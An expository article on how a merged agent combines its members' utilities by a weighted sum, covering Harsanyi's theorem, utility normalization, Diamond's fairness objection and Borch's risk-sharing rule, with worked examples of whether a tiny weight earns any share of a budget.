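# Merging agents by a weighted sum, and whether a small weight buys any resources

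## Utilities, weights and the set of efficient outcomes

In economics and decision theory, a merged agent is a single decision-maker that acts for several original agents or values after they combine. It usually chooses by a weighted sum. Each member's utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The merged agent multiplies each member's number by a fixed weight, adds the products and picks the option with the highest total. This method rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It states, roughly, that a coherent agent that never passes up a gain all its members want must act as though it maximized such a sum. Economists have used weighted sums to study how groups should share risks, and writers on artificial intelligence have applied them to machines that pool their goals.

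A very small weight does not by itself determine how many resources a member receives. The weight multiplies utility, so the amount also depends on how resources turn into utility.

### Lotteries and expected utility

Decision theorists model an uncertain option as a lottery, a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected utility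 of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it.

If we change the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella at home now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes. The distances between utilities therefore matter as well as their order.

Those distances come from choices between lotteries, an idea that Frank Ramsey had in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later took up. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveler likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery over the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is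 1.

In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that this works for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options.
- Transitivity: its preferences do not run in circles. Someone whose preferences did would pay a little for a swap somewhere on the way round, and end up where she began but poorer.
- Continuity: if one option lies between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
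- Independence: mixing each of two options with the same third option, at the same probability, never reverses the preference between them.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if it acts as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function.

The independence axiom has a consequence that matters for merging, which is that a lottery is never strictly better than all of its possible outcomes, because an average of utilities cannot exceed the largest of them. People sometimes break the axiom in ways that don't look foolish. The economist Maurice Allais found the best-known case in the early 1950s. In one version there are a hundred tickets, and people choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain sum. Then the organizer changes the 66 tickets, which paid $2,400 under either option,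 so that they pay nothing under either option. Many of the same people now choose the option with the $2,500 prize. By the independence axiom, this change should not affect the choice, because it is the same for both options. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the people are making a mistake or the axiom is flawed.

Even when all four conditions hold, an agent's choices determine its utility function only up to the position of zero and the size of the unit. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, for example, Bangkok must get 4. Each new number is four times the old one plus one, and every choice stays the same. This makes it hard to compare utilities between people. Two travelers could agree on every choice, including lotteries, even if one of them would love to go to Cardiff and the other thinks it is the least bad of three poor options. We can't see this difference in their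 choices, so a weight has no meaning until someone fixes the scale of the utility it multiplies.

### A major value, a minor value and a budget

Suppose a merged agent has a budget of R units of a single resource (money, land, energy) and two members, a major value with a large weight W and a minor value with a small weight w. A value "receives" resources when the merged agent spends them on what is good according to that value. If the minor value receives x units, its share is x/R, and at most R − x units are left for the major value. In the arithmetic, R is 100.

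A Pareto improvement is a change that is better for at least one member and worse for none. If the merged agent spends 60 units on the major value and 30 on the minor value and leaves 10 idle, spending the idle 10 on either value is a Pareto improvement. Once it has spent the whole budget, any transfer between the values hurts one of them, provided that both always gain from more. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which no Pareto improvement is possible. Here it contains every division that spends the whole budget, from 100 and 0 to 0 and 100. A division that leaves the minor value with nothing is as efficient as an even split, because efficiency in this sense does not measure fairness.

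A merged agent that gives every member a positive weight always chooses an outcome on the Pareto frontier. Any Pareto improvement would raise its weighted sum, so an outcome that allowed one could not have been its best option. Which point on the frontier it chooses is harder to determine and depends on the shape of the members' utility functions.

### Linear, concave and satiable utility

The umbrella and travel examples assign utilities to outcomes. The essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines the utility of a quantity of resources as the value of the best outcome the agent could attain with that quantity. Three shapes of this function matter here.

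Utility is linear in a resource when each additional unit adds the same amount of utility. A donor who cares only about the number of children vaccinated, and who pays a fixed price per dose, has linear utility in money. She values the millionth pound as much as the first, as long as there are children left to vaccinate.

Utility is concave when each further unit adds less than the one before. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli illustrated this in 1738 with a lottery ticket that costs 9,000 ducats and pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, at even odds. It makes sense for a rich man to buy the ticket, since it returns 10,000 on average, but not for a pauper, because the 9,000 he would risk are worth more to him than the 11,000 he might gain. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* also offers a general reason to expect concave utility, which is that an agent does the best things first, and the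 best things run out.

A satiable utility stops rising at some finite amount of resources. For example, a patient who needs a course of ten tablets gains nothing from an eleventh. Satiability is a stronger condition than being bounded above, since a concave utility can keep rising toward a limit without ever reaching it.

If the minor value is satiable, the frontier gets shorter. If 5 units fully satisfy it, for example, a division of 80 and 20 is no longer efficient, because moving 15 units to the major value raises the major value's utility without lowering the minor value's. The frontier then runs only from 100 and 0 to 95 and 5.

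Marginal utility is the utility gained from one more unit of a resource. As resources increase, it stays constant if utility is linear, falls if utility is concave, and is zero from some point on if utility is satiable. For example, suppose utility is the square root of resources, which is concave. The first of 100 units raises utility from 0 to 1, while the hundredth raises it from about 9.95 to 10, so the first unit adds roughly twenty times as much utility as the last.

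### The frontier as a picture

With the major value's utility on the horizontal axis and the minor value's on the vertical axis, each division of the budget is a point. If both utilities are linear, with one unit of utility for each unit of resource, the points run from (100, 0) through (50, 50) to (0, 100), and the frontier is a straight line. Moving a unit of resource from one value to the other gives the receiving value the same gain anywhere on the line. Measuring one utility on a finer scale changes the line's slope but leaves it straight. A straight stretch like this is called a flat frontier.

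Now let each utility be the square root of the resources received. The ends of the frontier are (10, 0) and (0, 10). An even split gives each value a utility of about 7.07, whereas the midpoint of a straight line between the ends would give each only 5. The frontier bulges outward and forms a quarter circle. Near its ends, a small loss to one value allows a much larger gain to the other. When the major value has everything, moving one unit to the minor value raises the minor value's utility by 1 and lowers the major value's by about 0.05.

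The same difference appears when a coin toss decides which value gets the whole budget. With linear utilities, the toss gives each value an expected utility of 50, the same as an even split, so neither option is better for either value. With square-root utilities, the toss gives each value 5 and the split gives 7.07. Concave utility makes an agent risk-averse, so two concave members do better to divide the budget than to gamble for it. With convex utility, each unit adds more than the one before. A comment under *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes how the plain sum of two utilities changes as a hoard moves from one agent to the other. With two concave agents, the sum peaks at a compromise in the middle, and with two convex agents, it peaks at one or both ends.

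Members whose utilities differ in shape can find Pareto improvements even when the total amount of resource stays the same. In the essay's example, Amicus has a concave utility and his friend Vespasian has a convex one. With even odds, either both will receive 10 pieces of gold or both will receive 40. They agree in advance that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold if they turn out poor, and that Amicus will give Vespasian the same amount if they turn out rich. Suppose the amount is 5, Amicus's utility is the square root of his gold and Vespasian's is the square of his. The pact then raises Amicus's expected utility from about 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. Both want the pact beforehand, though either may regret it once the result is known, and a merged agent would have to carry it out.

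### What a weight of one millionth might buy

A shopper with ten pounds to spend on apples finds two stalls selling identical ones, one of them cheaper. She spends all ten pounds at the cheaper stall, however small the difference in price. Economists call this a corner solution, an optimum in which some option, here the more expensive stall, receives nothing. If she were choosing between bread and cheese, she would probably buy some of each, since a first piece of cheese is worth more to her than a tenth loaf. A merged agent likewise puts each unit of resources where it adds most to its weighted sum. It ends in a corner, with nothing going to the minor value, if even the first unit given to that value would add less to the sum than the last unit given to the major value.

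The two values can be put on a common scale by setting each one's utility at 0 for receiving nothing and 1 for receiving the whole budget. A rule like this for fixing scales is called a normalization, and other rules are possible. Suppose the major value has a weight of 1 and the minor value has a weight of one millionth. Does the minor value get a millionth of the resources, nothing, or everything it wants?

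Each answer has some plausibility. A weight sounds like a share, so a millionth of the weight should seemingly bring a millionth of the budget. But an agent that counts the major value a million times as heavily may find a better use for every unit on the major value's side, leaving the minor value with nothing. And if the minor value needs only a few units of a vast budget, satisfying it completely takes very little from the major value.

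The same mathematics applies to two agents who have merged and to competing values inside one mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that a person's psychology is best represented by several rankings, one for narrow self-interest, one for self-interest broadened by sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both. Someone who expresses each ranking as a utility function and gives it a fixed weight chooses by the same weighted sum as two agents who have pooled their budgets. She also has the same trouble with scales, because any set of weights commits her to an answer about how much pleasure is worth how much knowledge or friendship, and there may be no right answer.

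## Harsanyi's theorem of 1955 and what its weights mean

Harsanyi came to weighted sums through a debate in welfare economics. Economists had largely stopped treating social welfare as the sum of everyone's utility, because critics doubted that anyone could measure utility or compare it between people. Abram Bergson had recommended replacing the sum with a "social welfare function", which could be any function of economic and other variables that suited one's ethical or political judgments. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that if society's judgments about risky options have to meet the same conditions of coherence as an individual's, much of this freedom disappears and mostly the choice of weights remains.

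Harsanyi had in mind an observer judging on behalf of a society, but the mathematics applies more widely. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, lists families, alien species pursuing common goals, a person unsure between several moral theories, and an AI acting for many humans. Hänni warns that in some of these cases it is far from obvious that the assumptions hold.

### The theorem and its Pareto condition

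Suppose there are several members and a set of lotteries over outcomes, where an outcome describes everything that any member cares about. Everyone uses the same probabilities. (Members with different beliefs raise a separate problem.) In the version that Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, give, the theorem has three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences over the lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.
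- The merged agent's preferences meet them too.
- If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, and at least one member finds it better, the merged agent prefers it. If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent.

Now pick any expected-utility functions that represent these preferences: U for the major value, u for the minor value and M for the merged agent. Then there are positive weights W and w, and a constant b, such that for every lottery p

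M(p) = W × U(p) + w × u(p) + b.

With more members, the sum has more terms. The constant raises or lowers every option equally, so it never affects a choice.

The third assumption is the Pareto condition in its strong form, which determines the signs of the weights. In 1955 Harsanyi used only the part about indifference. The formula still follows, but the weights can have any sign. Hänni gives the example of an agent whose utility is minus the sum of its members' utilities. This agent is indifferent whenever all its members are, so it satisfies the indifference part while working against all of them. Harsanyi suggested the stronger condition in a footnote to his 1955 paper, and according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, he used it in full only in 1992.

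An intermediate version appears in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an AI that would act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer ("coherent extrapolated volition", or CEV). The post assumes only that the AI prefers A to B whenever every person does, and that everyone agrees in this way on at least one pair of options. The indifference condition then follows. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. If we mix A with a small chance of C, and B with the same small chance of D, everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI does too. As the chance shrinks to zero, continuity implies that the AI cannot strictly prefer B to A. Swapping A and B in the argument shows that it cannot strictly prefer A to B either.

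This condition allows the minor value a weight of zero. A merged agent that followed only the major value would satisfy it, because any option that is better by both values is better by the major one. The strong condition requires the minor value's weight to be above zero, but allows it to be arbitrarily small.

### Why the utilities add up

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example with fruit to explain why utilities are combined by a sum rather than a product or a minimum. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Let Ann's utility for an apple be 0.6 and Bob's for a strawberry be 0.5. The joint scale measures how good an outcome is overall, with two coconuts at 0 and two bananas at 1. Suppose that a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob is at 0.7 on this scale, and the reverse is at 0.3.

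An apple is as good for Ann as a lottery that gives her a banana with 60 percent probability and a coconut otherwise. If Bob has a coconut either way, the Pareto condition lets us replace the apple with this lottery, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob has a joint value of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Likewise, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann has a joint value of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The joint value of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob can be found by comparing two coin tosses. On the first, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. On the second, heads gives Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob his strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple on either toss and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so neither prefers one toss to the other, and the joint ranking must treat the two as equal. Half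 the unknown value therefore equals half of 0.42 plus half of 0.15, so the unknown value is 0.57. Adding a bonus for both being satisfied at once would mean preferring the first toss to the second, although neither Ann nor Bob does.

The argument assumes that any fruit for Ann can go with any fruit for Bob. Harsanyi's own proof needed a similar assumption that he didn't state, as the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed out in 1983. The assumption is harmless in ethics, where we can imagine whatever cases we like, but it fails for two values that share a budget, since they cannot both receive all of it. A more general proof shows that the theorem holds without the assumption.

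### A general proof, with numbers

Hänni's proof covers any finite number of outcomes and uses only the indifference condition.

1. Write each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome, and each lottery as a list of probabilities. To get an expected utility, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up. If we move some probability from one outcome to another, the resulting change in expected utility depends only on the move and not on the lottery we started from. This is what it means for expected utility to be linear in probabilities.
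2. Consider every list we could build by multiplying the members' lists, and a list made up entirely of ones, by constants and adding the results. Mathematicians call this collection the span. The theorem amounts to the claim that the merged agent's list lies in the span.
3. Suppose it doesn't. Then part of the merged agent's list is left over, at right angles to everything in the span. Since this remainder is at right angles to the list of ones, its entries add up to zero, so it describes a way of moving probability between outcomes. Since it is also at right angles to every member's list, moving probability in this way leaves every member's expected utility unchanged.
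4. Start from a lottery that gives all outcomes equal chances, and make a small move of this kind. Every member is indifferent. The merged agent's expected utility changes, however, because its list has a part pointing in just this direction. That breaks the Pareto condition, so there can be no remainder.

As a check, suppose a budget of 100 units can go entirely to the major value, be split equally between the two values, or go entirely to the minor value. If both utilities are linear and run from 0 to 1, the major value's utilities for these three outcomes are (1, 0.5, 0) and the minor value's are (0, 0.5, 1). Suppose also that the merged agent likes compromise for its own sake and has utilities (0.9, 0.8, 0.1).

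The direction at right angles to the members' lists and to the list of ones is (1, −2, 1), which moves probability from the even split to the two extremes. If each outcome starts with a probability of one third and 0.1 moves from the split to each extreme, both members' expected utility stays at 0.5, but the merged agent's drops from 0.6 to 0.54. The merged agent therefore objects to a change that neither member minds. If it values the extremes at 0.9 and 0.1, it must value the split at 0.5 to be indifferent as well, and its list is then exactly 0.9 times the major value's plus 0.1 times the minor value's.

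Other weights also fit. Weights of 1 and 0.2 with a constant of −0.1 give the same list, and so do weights of 0.8 and 0 with a constant of 0.1. In this example, whatever raises one member's utility lowers the other's by the same amount, so choices reveal only the difference between the weights. A fourth outcome, in which the whole budget lies idle, can settle the weights themselves. Both members give it 0, and if the merged agent does too, the constant must be 0 and the weights must be 0.9 and 0.1. d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, give the general requirement for unique weights: for each member, there must be two lotteries such that every other member is indifferent between them and that member is not. For the minor value, an idle budget and a budget spent entirely on the minor value are such a pair.

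The idle budget also shows why the stronger Pareto conditions determine the signs of the weights. If the minor value had a weight of −0.1, the merged agent would rather leave the money idle than spend it on the minor value, even though spending it would hurt nobody. Hänni proves the general case with a separating hyperplane. The lists we can build with non-negative weights form a cone. If the merged agent's list lies outside the cone, a flat surface separates it from the cone, and the direction perpendicular to that surface describes a shift of probability that the merged agent dislikes but no member does.

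### Weights and scales

In the example, a merged agent with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the whole budget to the major value, because that scores 0.9 and an even split scores 0.5. If both values instead have diminishing returns, so that half the budget brings each to 0.95, the even split scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with the same weights, and the merged agent chooses it. Harsanyi's formula holds in both cases, so the weights alone don't determine how the resources are divided.

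The size of a weight isn't informative on its own either, because the theorem holds for whichever utility scales we pick, and the weights change with the pick. Suppose the major value has a weight of 1 and the minor value a weight of 0.001, and there are two options:

| | Major value's utility | Minor value's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6002 |
| Option 2 | 0.5995 | 0.9 | 0.6004 |

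The merged agent chooses option 2. If we multiply the minor value's utilities by 1,000, to 200 and 900, and divide its weight by 1,000, to one millionth, the sums are still 0.6002 and 0.6004, and no choice between options or lotteries will ever change. If we instead divide the original utilities by 1,000 and multiply the weight by 1,000, the minor value has a weight of 1, the same as the major value's. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk remove the weights from the formula altogether, since we can always choose utility scales that have the weights built in.

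Harsanyi partly recognized this in 1955. According to Mongin and Pivato, he accepted that each observer would have their own set of utility functions and hence their own weighting of the members. He later proposed choosing the functions so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato think none of the theorem's assumptions justifies this step. The same point came up in the discussion under the LessWrong post, where readers worried about a "utility monster", someone who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else and so seems to have a claim to all of them. The reply was that we can multiply the monster's utility function by a small coefficient.

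Calling a weight tiny therefore requires a normalization of the members' utilities. The most common rule assigns 0 to each member's worst outcome and 1 to its best. With equal weights, this rule gives what economists call relative utilitarianism, which several of them have derived from further axioms. Another rule fixes the value of a unit of resource, for instance by letting the first unit add exactly 1 to each member's utility.

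If both values have linear utility and would use the whole budget, the two rules give the same relative weights. They give different weights when the minor value is satiable. Suppose it needs only 5 of the 100 units. Under the 0-to-1 rule, each of those 5 units adds 0.2 to its utility, while each unit adds 0.01 to the major value's. Under the per-unit rule, each unit adds 1 to either value's utility. Giving the minor value a tenth of the major value's weight under the 0-to-1 rule is therefore equivalent to giving it twice the major value's weight under the per-unit rule. If the budget is 100 million units and the minor value still needs only 5, a millionth of the major value's weight under the 0-to-1 rule becomes 20 times the major value's weight under the per-unit rule.

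Both rules have an arbitrary element. The 0-to-1 rule depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the minor value's worst outcome was receiving nothing, and someone adds a much worse one, in which the merged agent destroys what the minor value is meant to promote. If receiving nothing scores 0.9 on the new scale, the range from nothing to the whole budget has shrunk from 1 to 0.1. The minor value would need ten times the weight to have the same influence on how the budget is spent. The per-unit rule avoids this, but with concave utility the choice of unit matters a great deal, since early units add far more than late ones. It also requires a single resource that both members use, whereas the 0-to-1 rule works for any outcomes.

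d'Aspremont and Mongin add a fairness condition that they call anonymity, under which exchanging two members' utility levels makes an outcome neither better nor worse, and equal weights follow. But the condition is of ethical interest only if a utility of 0.7 already means the same thing for both members, so it presupposes the comparison we were looking for. Agents who merge by bargaining don't need such a comparison, because they can settle on any weights that both accept. The numerical values of those weights will depend on the scales they use for their utilities.

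### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Harsanyi believed that his theorem supported utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of well-being. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up people's good and bad but never argued that adding was the right way to combine them, so a proof would have filled a gap.

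Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that the utilities in the theorem need not measure well-being, and the economist John Weymark later stated the objection formally. The utilities come from choices between lotteries. If a function u represents a person's ranking, so does the cube of u, or any other increasing transformation. We single out u because it lets us compute the value of a lottery as an average, which is no reason to think it measures how well the person's life goes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate what follows if utility and well-being differ. Suppose utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have utilities that sum to about 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 have utilities that sum to about 3.16. Maximizing the sum of utilities then favors equality, although total well-being is the same in both cases. This is prioritarianism,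 the view that gains matter more when they go to people who are worse off.

Harsanyi replied impatiently that if Sen agreed that society should maximize a weighted sum of these utilities, there was nothing to gain from refusing to call them welfare. He described the refusal as a "camouflage operation". Others have argued the point more carefully. The philosopher John Broome suggests that choices under risk can define amounts of well-being where no definite amounts existed before. If an even chance of a banana or a coconut is exactly as good for someone as an apple, then the step from coconut to apple is as large as the step from apple to banana. Greaves argues that Harsanyi could not have been wrong about this, because "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory. She compares it to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits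 through a door, but "twice as big" could refer to the side, the face or the volume until someone decides.

Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They accept that the theorem alone doesn't make these utilities a measure of well-being, but complain that the fiercest critics go from saying the utilities might not measure well-being to saying they do not. Several sets of further axioms would now justify treating the utilities as such a measure, and each set needs its own defense. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that one defense, due to Broome and Mathias Risse, points to a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, though he still found the defense inadequate on normative grounds. Greaves's reply seems strong against the charge that Harsanyi confused two quantities, but it is weaker as an argument for utilitarianism,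 because it makes the doctrine true partly by choice of definition.

Very little of this dispute matters for agents who are only merging. Each member wants the merged agent to act on that member's preferences, including those between gambles, and its utility function represents exactly these preferences. The theorem applies even to a member that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world and may have no well-being. The dispute becomes relevant when someone gives the weights an ethical meaning, for example by claiming that equal weights show equal concern for two people's welfare. Such a claim needs a common scale for the two people and a reason to think that the scale measures welfare.

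### Diamond's objection about fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond questioned the theorem's premise that the collective's preferences should satisfy expected utility theory. The economist Uzi Segal explains the objection with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and the two have equal weights. The sum is 1 whichever patient gets the kidney. If a coin decides, each patient has an expected utility of 0.5, and the sum is again 1.

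The weighted sum therefore gives tossing the coin the same score as giving the kidney to the first patient. Diamond thought that society should prefer the toss because it gives the second patient a "fair shake". But strictly preferring the toss means ranking a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom. With unequal weights, such as 1 for the first patient and 0.99 for the second, the toss scores 0.995 and giving the kidney to the first patient scores 1, so maximizing the sum means the first patient gets it every time.

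People seem to have such preferences. The economist Mark Machina imagined a mother with one present and two children, who would rather draw lots than choose which child gets it. He considered her rational, although expected utility theory cannot account for her preference.

Harsanyi made two replies in 1975. The first was that people who make moral judgments must meet the ordinary standards of rationality, to which Sen answered that the example was meant to test what those standards are. The second was that a "great lottery of life" had already decided who would be which person, and so had given both patients their fair chance. Simon Grant and colleagues answered in 2010 that a lottery over who one is and a lottery over what happens need not obey the same axioms. Harsanyi's second reply also seems unlikely to satisfy the second patient, who can fairly ask why an imaginary lottery should count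 instead of a real one.

We can favor the coin by taking the square root of each patient's expected utility before adding. The toss then scores about 1.41, against 1 for giving the kidney to either patient directly. The square root has to apply to the chances, before the coin lands. If we apply it to the results, all three policies score 1. The first formula still respects the members' unanimous preferences, but it gives up independence. As a result, an agent that always prefers tossing to choosing has the same reason to toss again once the coin has landed, unless it keeps track of having already tossed. Some philosophers would count the draw as part of the outcome, so that receiving a kidney after a fair draw differs from receiving it by decree. Expected utility theory can then favor the draw, but the outcomes take longer to describe, and there is some dispute about how far such redescription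 may go.

Agents with incompatible goals can run into the same problem when they merge. A coin toss may be the only arrangement both accept, but a merged agent that maximizes a fixed weighted sum never strictly prefers the toss.

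## Sharing rules from the 1960s: what a small weight buys

In the 1960s two economists, Karl Borch and Robert Wilson, worked out how the members' weights and the shapes of their utility functions determine what each member receives when a group shares risks. Borch studied insurance companies, and Wilson studied any group that takes a joint gamble and divides the proceeds. The same mathematics applies to a major and a minor value that share a budget.

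### Insurers who pool their losses

A single storm could ruin a company that insures every ship in one harbor. Insurance companies therefore buy insurance, called reinsurance, from one another. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, tried to describe this trade with ordinary market theory, treating risk as a commodity. He found a price at which supply equals demand, but companies that simply accept this price will not in general reach the Pareto frontier, so they have to negotiate to get there.

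Borch also described the agreements that would leave such negotiators with no way to make all of them better off. According to *Full Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Optimal Risk Sharing on an Infinite Menu* (2025), he showed that each of these agreements amounts to pooling the risks and then dividing the total loss. What each company pays depends on how much the pool loses, not on whose ships sank. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, calls this the mutuality principle and sees something like it in pandemics, which hurt almost everyone, though to different degrees.

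Each member's share depends only on the total because expected utility is a sum of utilities, one for each possible event, each multiplied by the event's probability. If all members agree on the probabilities, the pool can treat each possible total as a known budget and divide it in the best way. The probability multiplies everyone's utility in that event equally, so it has no effect on the best division. Bühlmann and Jewell (1979) remark in *Optimal Risk Exchanges* that the probabilities don't affect the form of the agreement.

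### The rule for two values

Suppose the merged agent has R units and gives x of them to the minor value. It chooses x to maximize

W × U(R − x) + w × u(x).

Write u′(x) for the minor value's marginal utility when it has x units, and U′(R − x) for the major value's when it has the rest. Moving one more small unit to the minor value adds w × u′(x) to the sum and takes away W × U′(R − x). If the gain is larger than the loss, the merged agent should keep moving units, and if it is smaller, the merged agent should move some back. At the best division, if both values receive something, the two must be equal:

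w × u′(x) = W × U′(R − x).

With more members, the weighted marginal utility is the same for everyone who receives something. Economists usually credit this rule to Borch, although Borch (1985), in *A Theory of Insurance Premiums*, wrote that Kenneth Arrow's earlier work really contained it. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, conclude that when payoffs are risky, the members' marginal utilities keep the same proportions to one another whatever the payoff turns out to be. Changing those proportions moves the group along the Pareto frontier.

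Suppose both utilities are square roots, with R = 100, W = 1 and w = 0.5. The marginal utility of √x is 1/(2√x), so the rule becomes √(100 − x) = 2√x. Squaring gives 100 − x = 4x, so x = 20. The minor value has half the major value's weight and gets a quarter as many resources. One more unit on either side would add about 0.056 to the sum. The sum is 11.18, compared with 10.61 for an even split and 10 if the major value gets everything.

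Borch warns in *Problems in the Economic Theory of Insurance* that the rule is valid only if every member's utility is increasing and concave. Suppose each utility is instead the square of the resources received, and the weights are equal. Splitting 100 units evenly between two values satisfies the rule but gives a sum of 5,000, the lowest of any division of the budget, while giving all 100 units to one value gives 10,000.

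### When the minor value gets nothing

The rule applies only if both values receive something. To test for a corner, we compare the weighted marginal utilities at the point where the major value has everything. With concave utilities, the minor value gets nothing exactly when

w × u′(0) ≤ W × U′(R).

If w × u′(0) is no larger than W × U′(R), moving the first unit to the minor value doesn't raise the sum, and later units help even less, because each adds less for the minor value and takes more from the major value. If w × u′(0) is larger, moving a small amount raises the sum, so leaving the minor value with nothing cannot be best. In the same way, the minor value gets the whole budget when W × U′(0) is no larger than w × u′(R). If the two sides are equal and both utilities are linear, every division gives the same sum.

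Insurance contracts with a deductible contain a corner of this kind. Arrow had shown that when an insurer charges a premium proportional to the expected payout, the customer's best contract is one in which the customer bears losses up to some amount D and the insurer pays everything above it. Borch derived the same contract as an efficient division of a loss between a customer with concave utility and an insurer with linear utility, with D determined by the weights. A small loss raises the customer's marginal utility too little to justify a payment from the insurer, but once the loss exceeds D, the insurer pays all of the excess, which keeps the customer's marginal utility from rising further.

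A member receives some resources at any positive weight if its marginal utility becomes infinite as its resources approach zero. In Borch's example, a member with utility ln(c + x), where x is its gain or loss, shares losses with a member whose utility is exponential. However large the total loss, the logarithmic member never pays more than c, because its marginal utility grows without limit near that point. Economists call such requirements Inada conditions. Aase (1993) uses them in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Syndicate* to prove that a group of reinsurers has a single set of equilibrium prices.

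### The merged agent's attitude to risk

Wilson (1968), in *The theory of syndicates*, studied the group's decisions as well as its shares. He defined a syndicate as a group of people who must make a common decision under uncertainty and will share the payoff. He asked when a syndicate has its own utility function and probabilities, so that we can treat it as one agent. Wilson (1967), in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, had already found a special case in which it does, with explicit formulas for combining the members' attitudes.

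If the members agree on probabilities and the weights are fixed, such a utility function always exists. The merged agent's utility for a budget R is the largest weighted sum it can get from R. In the square-root example, this is √(1² + 0.5²) × √R, or about 1.118 × √R. Multiplying utility by a positive constant doesn't change any choices, so the merged agent ranks gambles over the budget as each member would rank them for itself.

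That harmony is unusual. According to Pratt's *Efficient Risk Sharing* (2000), the exceptions are groups whose utilities are all exponential, all logarithmic or all the same power. In these groups each member's share is linear, meaning a fixed fraction of the payoff plus or minus a fixed sum. In other groups efficient shares are usually nonlinear, and the way the members split the payoff can change which gamble the group should take. Choosing between gambles at random may even benefit everyone. Borch thought the exceptional utility families too narrow to cover people's real attitudes to risk, but he noted that shipowners' mutual insurance clubs share losses almost linearly, perhaps because their members have similar preferences.

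Wilson also considered members who disagree about probabilities. He concluded that they can act as one coherent agent only if, in each event, their shares are linear in the payoff. Amershi and Stoeckenius corrected this in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules* (1983), which showed that linear shares are sufficient but not necessary. Their earlier draft, *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (1981), shows why. Two members with logarithmic utility who disagree about the odds can act as one logarithmic agent whose odds are the average of theirs. If one of the two has square-root utility instead, the pair can't act as one agent. But if a third member with square-root utility joins the two logarithmic ones, and its odds equal their average, all three can act as one agent even though their shares are not linear. This works because the logarithmic pair already acts as one agent,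 which agrees with the third member about the odds.

### Two values with the same shape

If both utilities are linear and each unit of resource adds one unit of utility to either value, moving a unit to the minor value changes the sum by w − W, so the heavier value gets the whole budget. A minor value with 99.9% of the major value's weight gets nothing, just like one with a millionth of it. Both values can receive something only if their weights are equal, in which case every division gives the same sum and the weighted sum doesn't favor any of them.

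With logarithms, a weight does behave like a share. The marginal utility of ln x is 1/x, so the rule becomes w/x = W/(R − x), and the minor value's share is

x/R = w/(W + w).

With logarithmic utilities, a value with a weight of one millionth gets almost exactly a millionth of the budget, however large the budget is. The weights are comparable because doubling any value's resources adds 0.69 to its utility, however much it had. The 0-to-1 rule for fixing scales doesn't work here, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

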